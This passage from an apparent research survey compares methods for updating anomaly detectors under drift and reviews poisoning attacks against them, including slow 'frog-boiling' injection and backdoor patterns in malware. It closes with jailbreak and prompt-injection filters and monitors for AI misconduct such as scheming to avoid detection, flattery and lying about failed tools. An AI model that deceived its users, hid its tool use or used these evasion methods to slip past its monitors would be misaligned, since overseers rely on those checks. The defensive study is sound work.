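After a signal, Mateen sorts the batch by reconstruction error, divides it into small groups and picks flows from every group, favouring those that represent many others or differ clearly from the rest. In the main experiments it picked 500 flows, or 1 per cent. An analyst labels them, and if the current model has an F1 above 99 per cent on these flows, nothing changes. Otherwise Mateen discards the attacks, adds the harmless flows to all the normal data collected so far and retrains a long-lived model on the combined data. It also trains a copy of that model on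 the new harmless flows alone. Whichever model does best on the 500 labelled flows handles the next batch. When the collection of models grows too large, Mateen merges the better copies and deletes the others.

OWAD keeps a fixed number of normal samples instead. When the reconstruction errors shift, it selects samples for labelling from the part of the distribution that has changed, and replaces outdated samples with new harmless ones. It then retrains the autoencoder but limits changes to the weights that mattered most for the old data. The table also includes INSOMNIA, a 2021 system that retrains a supervised classifier after every batch. All three updating systems received the same number of labels per update. The figures are F1 scores in per cent.

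| Test data | Frozen | INSOMNIA | OWAD | Mateen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017: train on two days, test on three | 88.1 | 78.5 | 85.1 | 92.2 |
| 2018 recordings: train on one week, test on the next | 94.7 | 96.9 | 85.0 | 97.0 |
| Kitsune: train on one recording, test on the others | 24.5 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 97.1 |
| Kitsune: switch back and forth between two recordings | 86.0 | 86.8 | 91.1 | 94.5 |

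Mateen outperforms the frozen detector by 4.13 percentage points on CIC-IDS2017 and 72.6 points on Kitsune. The second gain is much larger, but Kitsune's recordings come from separate attack scenarios in different environments. Training on one and testing on the others is more like moving a detector to another company than leaving it in place for a year.

On CIC-IDS2017, both OWAD and INSOMNIA did worse than the frozen detector. Alotaibi and Maffeis say OWAD did worse because it discarded old samples that were still valid. Their tests of Mateen's parts are consistent with this, since the long-lived model alone scored 92.7 on CIC-IDS2017, slightly better than the whole system. But it scored only 24.0 on a version of the Kitsune data with attacks spread evenly over the batches, because a few hundred new flows had little effect among hundreds of thousands of old ones. A long memory window involves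 the same trade-off, since it lags behind change. Mateen keeps both long-lived and short-lived models to avoid committing to one side.

Sending only the most unusual samples to a person worked poorly here. When Alotaibi and Maffeis made Mateen select the flows with the highest reconstruction errors, its F1 on CIC-IDS2017 fell to 83.6, again below the frozen detector. Most of those flows were attacks, which contain no information about how normal traffic had changed. Uncertainty sampling worked for Android malware because a classifier can learn from both classes.

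A budget of 1 per cent is also a lot of work for an analyst. On CIC-IDS2017 it comes to 14,500 labels for three days of traffic, which would take about six months at 80 a day. Flows may be quicker to label than malware, but hardly by enough to keep up with the traffic. Mateen could work with fewer labels. In a test where updates arrived ten batches late and the analyst labelled only 750 flows in total, its AUROC was still higher than those of the frozen detector and OWAD.

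### Old traffic that comes back

An updated model may forget activity that is still legitimate, or attacks that it used to recognise. For example, a detector updated only on the latest week would forget the monthly maintenance job in the NIST guide. Dragoi and colleagues found a partial remedy on the honeypot data. They trained a new network on each year's traffic and also trained it to imitate the previous network's predictions. This improved the AUROC on later years by about three points on average compared with two simpler training methods.

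*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea in DriftXpert, a supervised classifier that learns from new traffic without storing the old. Its drift detector groups old traffic into clusters in the classifier's learned space and draws a radius around each centre, equal to the mean distance plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It then compares how many old and new points fall outside. In one cluster of traffic from a large company, 39 of 4,265 older flows fell outside, while 1,926 of 10,326 newer ones did, about 20 times the share. DriftXpert then trains on the new traffic while keeping its internal representation close to the old model's, averages the old and new weights, and leaves the first layer unchanged.

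The company's traffic, recorded over several months in early 2026, provides one of the few recent tests on a working network. The table gives F1 scores for attacks, in per cent. SSF and A-NIDS are 2025 methods for updating a detector. SSF keeps representative new samples and discards outdated ones, while A-NIDS mixes new traffic with artificial copies of old traffic.

| System | Earlier traffic | Later traffic |
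|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 92.7 | 90.5 |
| Retrained on later traffic only | 61.4 | 96.2 |
| OWAD | 15.2 | 8.0 |
| SSF | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| A-NIDS | 64.0 | 95.8 |
| DriftXpert | 74.8 | 97.1 |

The frozen classifier lost only about two points, but it dropped from nearly 100 to 45 in a test on CIC-IDS2017, where Zha and colleagues had deliberately separated old data from new by distribution instead of by date. Such constructed tests therefore seem to overstate how much a few months without updates hurts performance, although one company's traffic is weak evidence about other networks or longer periods.

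DriftXpert was the best system on later traffic. It caught 98 per cent of attacks, compared with 89 per cent for the frozen classifier, and its false positive rate was 0.8 per cent rather than 1.6. But it flagged about 20 per cent of the earlier harmless traffic, compared with 3 per cent for the frozen classifier. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often old patterns return. OWAD's very poor result is hard to reconcile with its success on Kitsune. OWAD was designed for models trained only on normal data, so comparing it with supervised classifiers may not be fair.

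*Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* deals with optical-cable attacks that stop and later resume. Its detector updates after every batch of 100 measurements. If accuracy falls below a threshold such as 90 per cent, the detector replaces some of the recent harmless measurements with stored examples of past attacks, until attacks make up half the batch. It needed 6 per cent fewer batches to recover than a method that adds layers to the neural network. But the detector can measure its accuracy only after operators go back and mark the attacks it missed.

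In *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the need for updates by selecting stable features before training. They score each feature on how much it changes from one period to the next and how far it has moved from its starting point, so that they don't mistake slow, steady drift for stability. Many of the candidate features describe which machines connect to which, a pattern that a port scan almost inevitably changes. In one test on network traffic, the chosen features scored 0.60 on a measure of retained performance at the end of the test, against 0.38 for ordinary flow measurements. This method slows the decline in performance without training the model on new data, but does not stop it.

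### Where the trust lies

All of these methods need some reason to believe that new data are what they seem.

| Method | New data that enter the model | What the operator trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining on Android apps | All new apps, or the least certain ones | Verdicts of antivirus programs, used in place of human labels |
| CADE | Samples far from every known class | Human labels |
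| Transcendent | None automatically | The classifier's own verdict if p is high enough, otherwise a person |
| OWAD and Mateen | Selected flows labelled harmless | Human labels |
| DriftXpert | Recent harmless and hostile traffic | An existing security system's verdicts, checked by experts |
| Optical-cable detector | Each new batch | Labels that operators add later |
| Stable features | None | The features' past behaviour |

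Cheaper methods update the detector without human help. Some train on every recent batch without filtering it, and others train a model on labels it estimated itself. Alotaibi and Maffeis warn that both can lead to self-poisoning, in which a detector mistakes an attack for normal activity, trains on it and becomes more likely to repeat the mistake, even if no attacker planned this.

Few of the experiments include an attacker who plans the change. Zha and colleagues exclude change caused by an adversary from their threat model, although they consider attackers who disguise their traffic as an ordinary shift. Alotaibi and Maffeis leave poisoning to future work. The honeypot and Android experiments replay recorded data, which contain many real attacks but none designed to mislead the detector under test.

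The closest substitute is a test in which Alotaibi and Maffeis gave Mateen wrong labels for 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the selected flows. Its AUROC stayed above the frozen detector's even at 50 per cent. But they chose the errors at random, so the errors did not push the model in any particular direction. An attacker would choose flows that push it in a direction they want, and could use flows that an honest analyst would correctly label harmless. Mateen's small selection may make this easier, because each temporary copy learns from at most 500 new flows out of 50,000. An attacker who gets 25 harmless-looking flows into that selection supplies at least 5 per cent of the copy's new training data, however small their share of the whole batch.

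## Experiments on injecting data, and on defences that still allow updating

Alotaibi and Maffeis gave Mateen wrong labels at random. When researchers instead choose the injected data with a goal in mind, a modest amount is often enough to make a detector that keeps learning miss attacks, although a few detectors have proved hard to poison. Several defences limit the damage and still allow updates. Researchers have tested few of these defences against an attacker who knows how they work, and hardly any against such an attacker while normal data were also changing.

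### Tilting a model of backbone traffic

The most thorough early experiments attacked a detector for Abilene, a research network that linked 12 sites across the United States. The traffic from one site to another is a flow, and Abilene had 144 of them. Every five minutes, the detector received the total traffic on each of 54 links, but no measurements of individual flows. A denial-of-service attack along one flow adds traffic to every link on its route, but the addition is easy to miss on a busy link.

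Lakhina, Crovella and Diot designed the detector in 2004 around principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions captured most of the variation in the 54 numbers. The detector treats variation along those four as normal. For each new set of measurements, it computes the residual, the part that lies outside those four directions, and raises an alarm if the residual is too large.

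An example with two links shows how an attacker can exploit this. If traffic on both always rises and falls by the same amount, a plot of one against the other is a line at 45 degrees, and an attack that adds 100 units to the first link alone lands 71 units from that line. An attacker can tilt the line towards the first link's axis by sending extra traffic over that link at irregular times while the detector is training, because PCA follows the direction of greatest variance. If the extra traffic varies independently and has twice the variance of the normal traffic, the line is 22.5 degrees from the axis, and the same attack lands only 38 units from the line. The attacker mainly rotates the model here, rather than moving it as in the attack on the mean-and-radius detector.

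Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested a PCA-based detector against an attacker who controls one site. They trained the detector on a week of real traffic containing injected data, then simulated denial-of-service attacks during the following week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4 per cent of attacks. Adding an average of 4 per cent to the traffic on the poisoned links doubled that rate, and adding 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent. Keeping more than four principal components did not help.

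Nelson's 2010 thesis reports a fuller version of the experiment, with a simulated attack on every flow in every five-minute interval of the test week. The results depended on what the attacker knew:

| Attacker's knowledge | Attacks missed with 10% extra traffic |
|---|---|
| No poisoning, for comparison | 3.67% |
| Current load on one incoming link | 28% |
| All traffic on the network, including future traffic | 38% |

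No attacker could have the knowledge assumed in the last row, so it is a rough upper limit. An attacker who knew nothing about the traffic and injected data at random did less damage than either of the other two attackers. With around 30 per cent extra traffic, the all-knowing attacker evaded the detector nine times in ten, but Nelson thought that so much traffic would probably reveal the poisoning. The baseline in these tests makes the detector look better than it usually was, because Nelson chose the weeks in which it missed the fewest attacks. Even in those weeks, attacks on two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles could evade the detector without poisoning, because the clean model already treated variation along those flows as normal.

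Operators were expected to retrain this detector every week, which makes slow poisoning possible. In these tests, each new model trained on the previous week's traffic, minus whatever the old model had flagged. An attacker who increased traffic on the target links by 5 per cent a week had a 50 per cent chance of evading the detector after three weeks. Reaching the same chance in a single week took an increase of about 18 per cent. The detector rejected only about 5 per cent of the slowly injected traffic. With growth of 15 per cent a week, it rejected much more at first, but after a month the model was so distorted that rejections fell to the level of the slower attacks. The group's *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) likewise concludes that a gradual attack needs much less injected traffic and takes only moderately longer.

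These slow attacks ran on simulated traffic that had daily and weekly cycles but no lasting change. Nelson had six months of real Abilene traffic, but it changed so much that the detector often worked poorly from one week to the next, even without an attacker. Nelson argues that a detector which fails under ideal conditions would also fail under realistic ones. That argument is reasonable for the attack but much weaker for defences, because a defence that works on stable traffic may reject the legitimate change that made retraining necessary.

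### ANTIDOTE

PCA looks for the directions in which the data has the largest variance. A few extreme values can easily tilt these directions, because variance depends on squared distances. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence, also called ANTIDOTE, that looks instead for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of a set of values from their own median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 it is 1, and it is still 1 if the last value becomes 500, while the standard deviation jumps from 1.6 to 222. An attacker needs to control about half the values to change the median absolute deviation without limit. No simple formula gives the best directions, so ANTIDOTE searches for them by trying a grid of angles and then a finer grid around the best one.

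ANTIDOTE also needs a new threshold. The original detector sets its threshold by assuming that the residuals follow a bell-shaped distribution, but Nelson found that large residuals were more common than this predicts. The old threshold would have flagged far too much normal traffic when combined with the robust components. ANTIDOTE therefore fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and estimates its centre and width from medians so that an attacker can't easily widen it.

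The cost on clean data was small. ANTIDOTE's AUROC was slightly below that of PCA, and it was already the better detector when injected traffic reached 5 per cent. At any given level of poisoning, attacks evaded it about half as often. It also did much better against slow poisoning:

| Weekly growth | Attacks missed by PCA | Attacks missed by ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | More than 50% after ten weeks | Less than 20% after ten weeks |
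| 5% | 50% after three weeks | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls |
| 15% | More than 70% after three weeks | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls |

The figures in the last two rows fall because ANTIDOTE rejects a growing share of the injected traffic as its volume rises, so less of it enters the next week's training data. PCA incorporates the early injected traffic into its model and therefore accepts more of it later.

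However, all of these attacks were designed for PCA. The all-knowing attacker did the most damage to PCA and the least to ANTIDOTE, which suggests that its plan was poorly suited to ANTIDOTE, and that ANTIDOTE may still have a weak point. The crudest strategy, which adds a fixed amount of traffic at random times, kept its modest effect because it shifts about half of the data. Nelson doubts that any attack could completely defeat ANTIDOTE, but leaves the worst case open.

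ANTIDOTE also has a drawback that tests on clean data would not reveal. Medians are little affected by changes in a small part of the data, whether those changes are malicious or legitimate. If one site began a legitimate transfer that ran for three hours every night, it would occupy an eighth of the week's measurements. ANTIDOTE would probably leave the transfer out of its model and keep flagging it, while ordinary PCA might well include it within a week. The slow-poisoning simulations contained no lasting change of this kind.

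### Small lies on a live network

Slow poisoning has also worked outside simulation. Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2009), in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, studied network coordinates, which file-sharing programs such as Vuze have used to estimate the delay between two computers without measuring it. Each computer has a position in an imaginary space, and the distance between two positions stands for the delay. In Vivaldi, a common version, each computer regularly asks others for their positions, measures the real delay to them and moves a little so that the distances match the delays better. A computer that lies about its position makes the others move to the wrong places.

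Zage and Nita-Rotaru had added two filters to stop such lies. One rejects a report that is too far from earlier reports, and the other rejects a report that has changed too quickly. Accepted reports join the history used to judge later ones, so the filters have the same weakness as the mean-and-radius detector. Stricter limits would leave less room for lies, but honest computers would then ignore each other's genuine changes, making their own positions inaccurate. Chan-Tin and colleagues knew of no study that had found the best compromise.

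They ran the filtered system on roughly 400 computers in PlanetLab, a worldwide test network. Their attackers reported positions that were only slightly wrong and increased the error in small steps. Without attackers, the typical estimate was 11 per cent off. With attackers making up 5 per cent of the computers, it was 28 per cent off after two hours and 57 per cent off after 14. Random false reports did less damage to a system with no filters, even though 11 per cent of the computers sent them. The error in that system stayed between 20 and 23 per cent.

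The attack was slow only in that each step was small. *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, a longer 2011 version by Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues, reports that after 14 hours honest computers had contacted each malicious one only about ten times.

The longer version also tests two stronger defences. In the first, trusted computers that talk only to one another measure how much a position normally changes, and the other computers use those figures to judge what they receive. The second, called Veracity, asks several witnesses to confirm a reported position. Attackers still split the network into two groups under each defence. Under the first, the typical error hardly rose, so an operator watching it would have noticed little. The trusted data failed because the system used them to limit the size of each step, not to tie a computer to its correct position, so an attacker could still take many acceptable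 steps in one direction. The witnesses had a similar problem, since they approved any report whose error was below a limit.

Chan-Tin and colleagues concluded that statistical filters and reputation could not secure network coordinates, because any such system must accept some change. A later defence uses the physical rules that the springs in Vivaldi imply about how forces and movements should balance. False positions break these rules, so the defence discards updates that violate them. It kept a 500-computer PlanetLab network working when 30 per cent of the computers were carrying out slow poisoning, and made estimates about 25 per cent more accurate when there was no attack. The defence relies on knowledge of how the system works, which an ordinary detector of office traffic does not have.

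### Industrial sensors

Physical structure may also explain why autoencoders that monitor industrial sensors and keep retraining on their readings at first appeared to resist poisoning. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), Kravchik and Shabtai attacked these detectors with two algorithms they created for choosing the injected readings. Both could hide some attacks, but only certain types and sizes. On data from a water-treatment testbed, neither hid any of the ten relevant attacks. Sensor readings in a plant constrain one another, since a running pump must change a flow or a water level somewhere, so false readings from one sensor are harder to make plausible.

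*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, a 2021 version with Biggio as a co-author, drops the earlier, reassuring title and presents the same two types of algorithm as effective on both artificial data and real testbed data. A 2022 version adds a simulated chemical plant and stresses how difficult it is to poison a process whose controllers react to the false readings. The early result is therefore best read as evidence that poisoning such detectors takes more work, not that they are immune.

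### Drift detectors as targets and as alarms

To get past a malware classifier that retrains on unusual samples, an attacker must make the classifier label the malware as benign and keep the drift detector from sending it to a human analyst. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, by Yang, Lie and Papernot, tests the classifier and drift detector together on Windows and Android programs. The drift detectors are CADE, which measures distances from class centres in an autoencoder's learned space, and Transcendent.

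The attacker in these tests knows a tenth of the original training data and submits harmless programs that contain a hidden pattern. An analyst correctly labels them harmless. The retrained classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless programs, so it accepts malware that contains the pattern.

Against the classifier alone, this worked almost perfectly. The most effective version got every modified Windows malware program accepted after adding 100 poisoned programs, or about 0.3 per cent of the training data. Adding 1,000 gave the same result. But when the malware also had to stay off the analyst's list of 500, adding more poisoned programs sometimes made the attack less successful.

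This happens because the autoencoder also retrains on the poisoned programs. It must be able to reconstruct each program's features from a compressed version, so it has to keep different programs apart, and room near the centre of the harmless class is limited. As more poisoned programs arrive, the autoencoder places those with the hidden pattern further out. Malware that carries the pattern moves out with them and looks more suspicious.

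In one test with a small autoencoder on Windows programs, the average distance between the modified malware and the centre of the harmless programs rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned programs increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. On Android programs, which have about seven times as many features, the distance rose even with the larger autoencoder. The protection is therefore an unintended effect that depends on how crowded the learned space is.

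Yang, Lie and Papernot did not test an attacker who adjusts to this effect, most obviously by injecting less. In their tests, every program added during retraining was poisoned. In practice, most new samples would come from ordinary users, and it is unclear whether these samples would dilute the poison or take up the space near the centre and strengthen the effect.

Drift detectors might also warn the operator of poisoning. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested this in *Online AutoML*, using classifiers that learn continuously from the traffic of internet-connected devices. They either mislabelled training samples or added random noise to the samples' measurements. The most sensitive drift detector they tried, EDDM, raises an alarm when a classifier's mistakes get closer together. The table shows how many alarms it raised in three of the tests.

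| Classifier and type of poisoning | No poison | 40% poisoned | All poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree, wrong labels | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Leveraging bagging (a group of trees), noise | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Random patches (another group of trees), noise | 13 | 1 | 0 |

An operator could not have told from these alarm counts that the data had been poisoned. The first classifier produced as many alarms on clean data as on data with 40 per cent of the labels wrong, and the third produced the fewest when the data were worst.

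Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether alarms coincided with poisoned samples. Only one of the 24 alarms in the second row did, and none did in any test with wrong labels. These results are hard to interpret, because if 40 per cent of samples are poisoned and alarms occur at random, about ten of the 24 should coincide with poisoned samples. When every training sample is poisoned, every alarm on the training stream should coincide with one. The alarms and the poisoned samples are probably in different parts of the data, so the counts in the table are better evidence than the overlap.

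The study's own defence, which trains each classifier on an additional poisoned copy of every batch, can do serious harm when it is poorly matched to the data. With all labels wrong, it raised the F1 score of the random-patches classifier from 0.05 to 0.90, but with no attack it lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.12. A likely reason is that poisoning the copy reverses its labels. If there are only two classes, this corrects the labels when all of them are wrong but adds errors when the data is clean.

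In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk assumed that ordinary drift detectors cannot tell real change from injected change. They trained a neural network to model the stream, designing it to be less sensitive to corrupted samples but still signal real change. They also proposed measuring how much performance a drift detector loses on a poisoned stream. On benchmark streams, their detector lost less than its competitors.

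Such a detector can plausibly recognise scattered corruption, which doesn't form a consistent pattern. A coherent false pattern is harder to recognise, and if it exactly matches a legitimate change, then by the two-worlds argument no method that uses only the stream can tell them apart. The tests used simulated attacks that were not designed around the new detector, so they do not show how close an informed attacker could get to an exact match.

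### Filtering the training data

Another approach is to inspect new data before the detector learns from them. Nelson describes a method called Reject On Negative Impact for the spam filter SpamBayes, which learns from the words in labelled e-mails. The method counters spam padded with ordinary words, which teaches the filter to block ordinary mail. In a collection of 10,000 e-mails, about 100 messages full of dictionary words made the filter unusable.

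For each new e-mail, the defence trains one filter with it and one without it, then compares the two on e-mails whose correct labels are known. If the new e-mail causes noticeably more mistakes, the defence discards it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011, which predates NIST's publication of the same title) reports that this caught every dictionary message. The filter's accuracy on ordinary mail fell from 98 to 95 per cent, while its accuracy on spam rose from 80 to 87 per cent.

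Nelson also notes that training so many filters takes a lot of computing power, and that the defence may exclude a new kind of spam from training because learning from it worsens results on old e-mails. The trusted reference e-mails must therefore be kept up to date. The method would probably also miss poison aimed at a single future message, since such poison might cause no mistakes on the test set. SpamBayes learns from labelled examples of both spam and legitimate mail, so the defence can measure harm directly, but a detector that learns only from normal data has no such measure.

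*Casting out Demons* (Cretu et al., 2008) proposes a filter to remove attacks from training data. The filter divides the data into short periods and trains a separate model on each. It then tests every item against every model and removes items that too many models classify as abnormal. This assumes that an attack appears in only a few periods, while normal activity appears in most.

Suppose there are 30 daily models and the filter removes anything that more than half of them flag. At most one model will accept a worm that is active on only one day, so the filter removes it. But if the office installs a new backup program, the filter will also remove its traffic until the program has run on 15 of the 30 days. An attacker who injects the same harmless-looking pattern for 15 days will also get it accepted, so the filter helps against brief contamination but delays patient attackers about as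 long as it delays legitimate change.

Cretu and colleagues recognised that an attacker could target the training data of one site, and proposed combining models from several networks so that a pattern found on only one of them is treated as suspicious even if it lasts. This helps against an attacker with access to one network, but it also makes legitimate patterns that are unique to a site look suspicious.

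### Waiting for a known cause

In *Post–Patch Retraining for Host–Based Anomaly Detection*, Locasto, Cretu and colleagues propose a way to update a detector without judging the data. They consider detectors that model how a program behaves, as Forrest and colleagues did with system calls. A software patch makes such a model outdated. Retraining from scratch can take hours or days, and gradual retraining allows slow poisoning. Locasto and colleagues want the model to change only when the software does, and only in the parts that the patch affects. For example, if a patch stops one function from calling another, the update removes that pair of calls from the model and leaves the rest alone.

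This is practical only if most patches are small. Locasto and colleagues examined 11 security patches for programs such as Apache, Firefox and the file-sharing program Samba, and counted the changes each made to the order of operations and to the data passed between them. Ten made between one and 22 changes, and the other, for Samba, made 138. For patches that alter behaviour widely, the researchers suggest retraining on an archive of clean inputs instead.

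They did not run the patched programs or build the tool that would update a detector, so the survey shows only that the idea is feasible. The approach also handles only changes caused by patches. People can begin to use a program differently without anyone patching it, and the nightly uploads from the office could grow for a year without a software update. The advantage is that an attacker can no longer poison the detector slowly through the data and has to tamper with the patch or its description instead. That is usually much harder than sending traffic, although attackers have compromised software suppliers before.

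### Caps, rollback and a second detector

Three simpler defences leave the learning method unchanged. The first limits how much weight any one source has in training. If every customer account had equal weight, an attacker would need between 58 and 179 fake accounts for every 1,000 honest ones to reach Kloft and Laskov's web exploits. This cap is less effective when accounts are easier to create, and Chan-Tin and colleagues note that in many file-sharing networks a single attacker can easily pose as a large share of the computers. A cap also slows adaptation when a few large customers legitimately change their behaviour, and it can't protect a profile built from one machine's data.

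Rollback means storing old versions of the model and restoring one after discovering an attack. It cannot prevent the first theft, and slow poisoning makes it hard to choose a version. In the upload example, the adaptive detector's mean is about 171 gigabytes when the theft happens. The version from four weeks earlier has a mean of about 152, still nearly four times the original 40. The operator would have to go back a year to remove all the poison and would lose every legitimate change since then. Kloft and Laskov's guard restores the original centre automatically when false positives rise, so it also loses every legitimate change learned since the start.

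The last option is to run a frozen detector beside the adaptive one and have a person investigate when they disagree. In the upload example, the frozen detector raises its first alarm in week 11, when the adaptive one has still raised none. A technician then investigates the growth and, if it has a legitimate cause, resets the frozen detector's mean to the current upload size. At 3 per cent growth a week, this leads to eight checks in a year instead of an alarm every night for more than nine months.

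The disagreement reveals a series of steps, each too small to notice, as one difference large enough to investigate, though it does not show which explanation is correct. The intruder now has to pass eight inspections, any of which could reveal the worthless files. This defence can fail if a technician approves the eighth request because the first seven were harmless.

The evidence differs greatly between defences. The table separates tests in which the attacker planned the attack to get around the defence from tests that used legitimate change.

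| Defence | What it assumes | Attacker who knows the defence | Legitimate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIDOTE | Most training data are clean | Not tested | Ordinary weekly variation only |
| Outlier filters for network coordinates | Lies are large or sudden | Tested, and failed | Live network |
| Rejecting harmful e-mails | The known e-mails are clean and current | Not tested | Not tested |
| Models from separate periods | Attacks are brief | Considered for attacks on one site | Real traffic, but no separate test of change |
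| Updates tied to patches | Patches are honest and explain the change | Not tested | 11 real patches, on paper |
| Trained detector of adversarial drift | Injected change differs from real change | Not tested | Benchmark streams |
| Cap on each source | Identities are costly to create | Tested as a limit on the attacker's share, and held | None, since the traffic had no trend |
| Rollback | Someone discovers and dates the attack | Analysis only | Analysis only |
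| Frozen and adaptive detectors together | A person can find the cause | Analysis only | Analysis only |

The two defences tested against an informed attacker restrict different things. Filters for network coordinates limited the size of each step, so the attackers took more steps. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, limiting the attacker's share of the data limited the total distance the attacker could move the model, and this limit held. But normal traffic did not change in those simulations, and a limit that is tight enough at first may be too loose once normal traffic has moved closer to an attack.

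## Experiments on filters for language models and AI agents

Companies that run language models face the same conflict as network operators. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page, e-mail or other text that the model reads during a task. People keep inventing new attacks of both kinds, and harmless use also changes as users bring new languages, subjects and tools. A filter can keep up with these changes by learning from what users send, but some users are attackers who may try to corrupt what it learns.

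A filter can monitor text, the model's internal activations, or an agent's actions. Activations are the numbers each layer of a neural network computes as it reads a prompt. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a web browser. For text, a common anomaly score is perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a passage. Perplexity is high for the gibberish that some automated jailbreaks add to a request. For activations, researchers often use the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where normal data vary more, so the mean-and-radius detector's ball becomes an ellipsoid.

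### Learning from harmless prompts

Detectors that learn only from harmless prompts can appear almost perfect. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested a Mahalanobis detector fitted to the activations that 414 harmless questions produced in LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text as input. The detector had an AUROC of 0.99 against three collections of jailbreaks it had never seen.

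However, the harmless test questions came from the same collection as the training data. The paper also tested JailDAM, an earlier detector that learns only from harmless examples, on unfamiliar harmless material such as questions about medical images. JailDAM still caught 95 per cent of the attacks, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95 to 57 per cent, and its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71.

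The paper's remedy is to give the detector some known attacks as well, and to score each prompt by

distance to the nearest group of harmless prompts − distance to the nearest group of known attacks

An unfamiliar medical question is far from both the harmless examples and the known attacks, so its score stays moderate, while a jailbreak should lie closer to the known attacks. In a harder test with one type of attack held out, adding a model of known attacks to JailDAM raised its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92. The best of the new detectors reached an AUROC of 0.99 on LLaVA, but at its chosen threshold it flagged 15 per cent of harmless prompts. It also failed on attacks spread over several messages until its training data included five to ten such attacks.

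In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) got better results from an autoencoder trained only on harmless inputs. At each layer of the model, a simple classifier estimates how likely the input is to be harmful, and the autoencoder learns how these estimates normally vary from layer to layer. On six kinds of jailbreak absent from training, the average AUROC was 0.97 to 0.98 across three models. Unfamiliar harmless prompts still received low scores, and adding harmful examples to the autoencoder's training data did not consistently improve results.

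The layer classifiers had already learned from plainly harmful requests, so this result does not necessarily contradict JailDAM's. When Liang and colleagues removed the classifiers and gave the autoencoder raw activations, its performance collapsed. As with CLAD on network traffic, learning from some known attacks or harm seems to be very useful, even if the final detector models only normal data.

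### Unseen attacks at a low false positive rate

These AUROC figures don't show how many attacks a filter catches when false alarms must be rare. Measuring this for unseen attacks is also difficult because public guard models, language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, may have been trained on most published attacks. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure absent from it. Some are jailbreaks, and others are misconduct by the assistant, such as claiming that a failed tool call succeeded.

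The table shows the percentage of each kind that a guard model with nine billion parameters caught, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent on familiar harmless conversations.

| Unseen failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
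| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 31.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8 per cent for the guard model alone and 45.7 per cent for the full combination, because they also count a familiar kind of unsafe conversation. Whether or not that kind is counted, anomaly detection adds seven or eight percentage points. In another family of models, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well with anomaly detection as one with 32 billion parameters did without it. But none of the methods tested with the nine-billion-parameter model caught even a fifth of the insecure code or of either kind of deception about tools.

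In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested filters on twelve families of published jailbreaks. One filter was MTK, introduced in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). At each layer, MTK ranks a set of harmless and harmful reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt, then uses an isolation forest to judge whether the pattern of ranks is unusual for a harmless prompt. Tehabsim and colleagues compared MTK with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of the same reference prompts. These prompts included plainly harmful requests but no jailbreaks from the twelve families. The table shows the average percentage of jailbreaks caught with a target false positive rate of 1 per cent.

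| Protected model | MTK | Linear probe | Perplexity of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 12.5 | 36.3 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3 | 17.4 | 41.6 | 16.0 |
| Mistral | 16.0 | 28.6 | 12.3 |
| Vicuna | 36.9 | 18.8 | 8.5 |

The classifier beat the anomaly detector on three of the four models. On Vicuna, MTK's actual false positive rate was 2 per cent, twice the target. MTK's average AUROC was still between 0.91 and 0.96. Perplexity did poorly on average, but on three of the four models it caught every attack in one family that adds an optimised string of text. MTK missed nearly all of those attacks at this setting, which supports using several detectors together.

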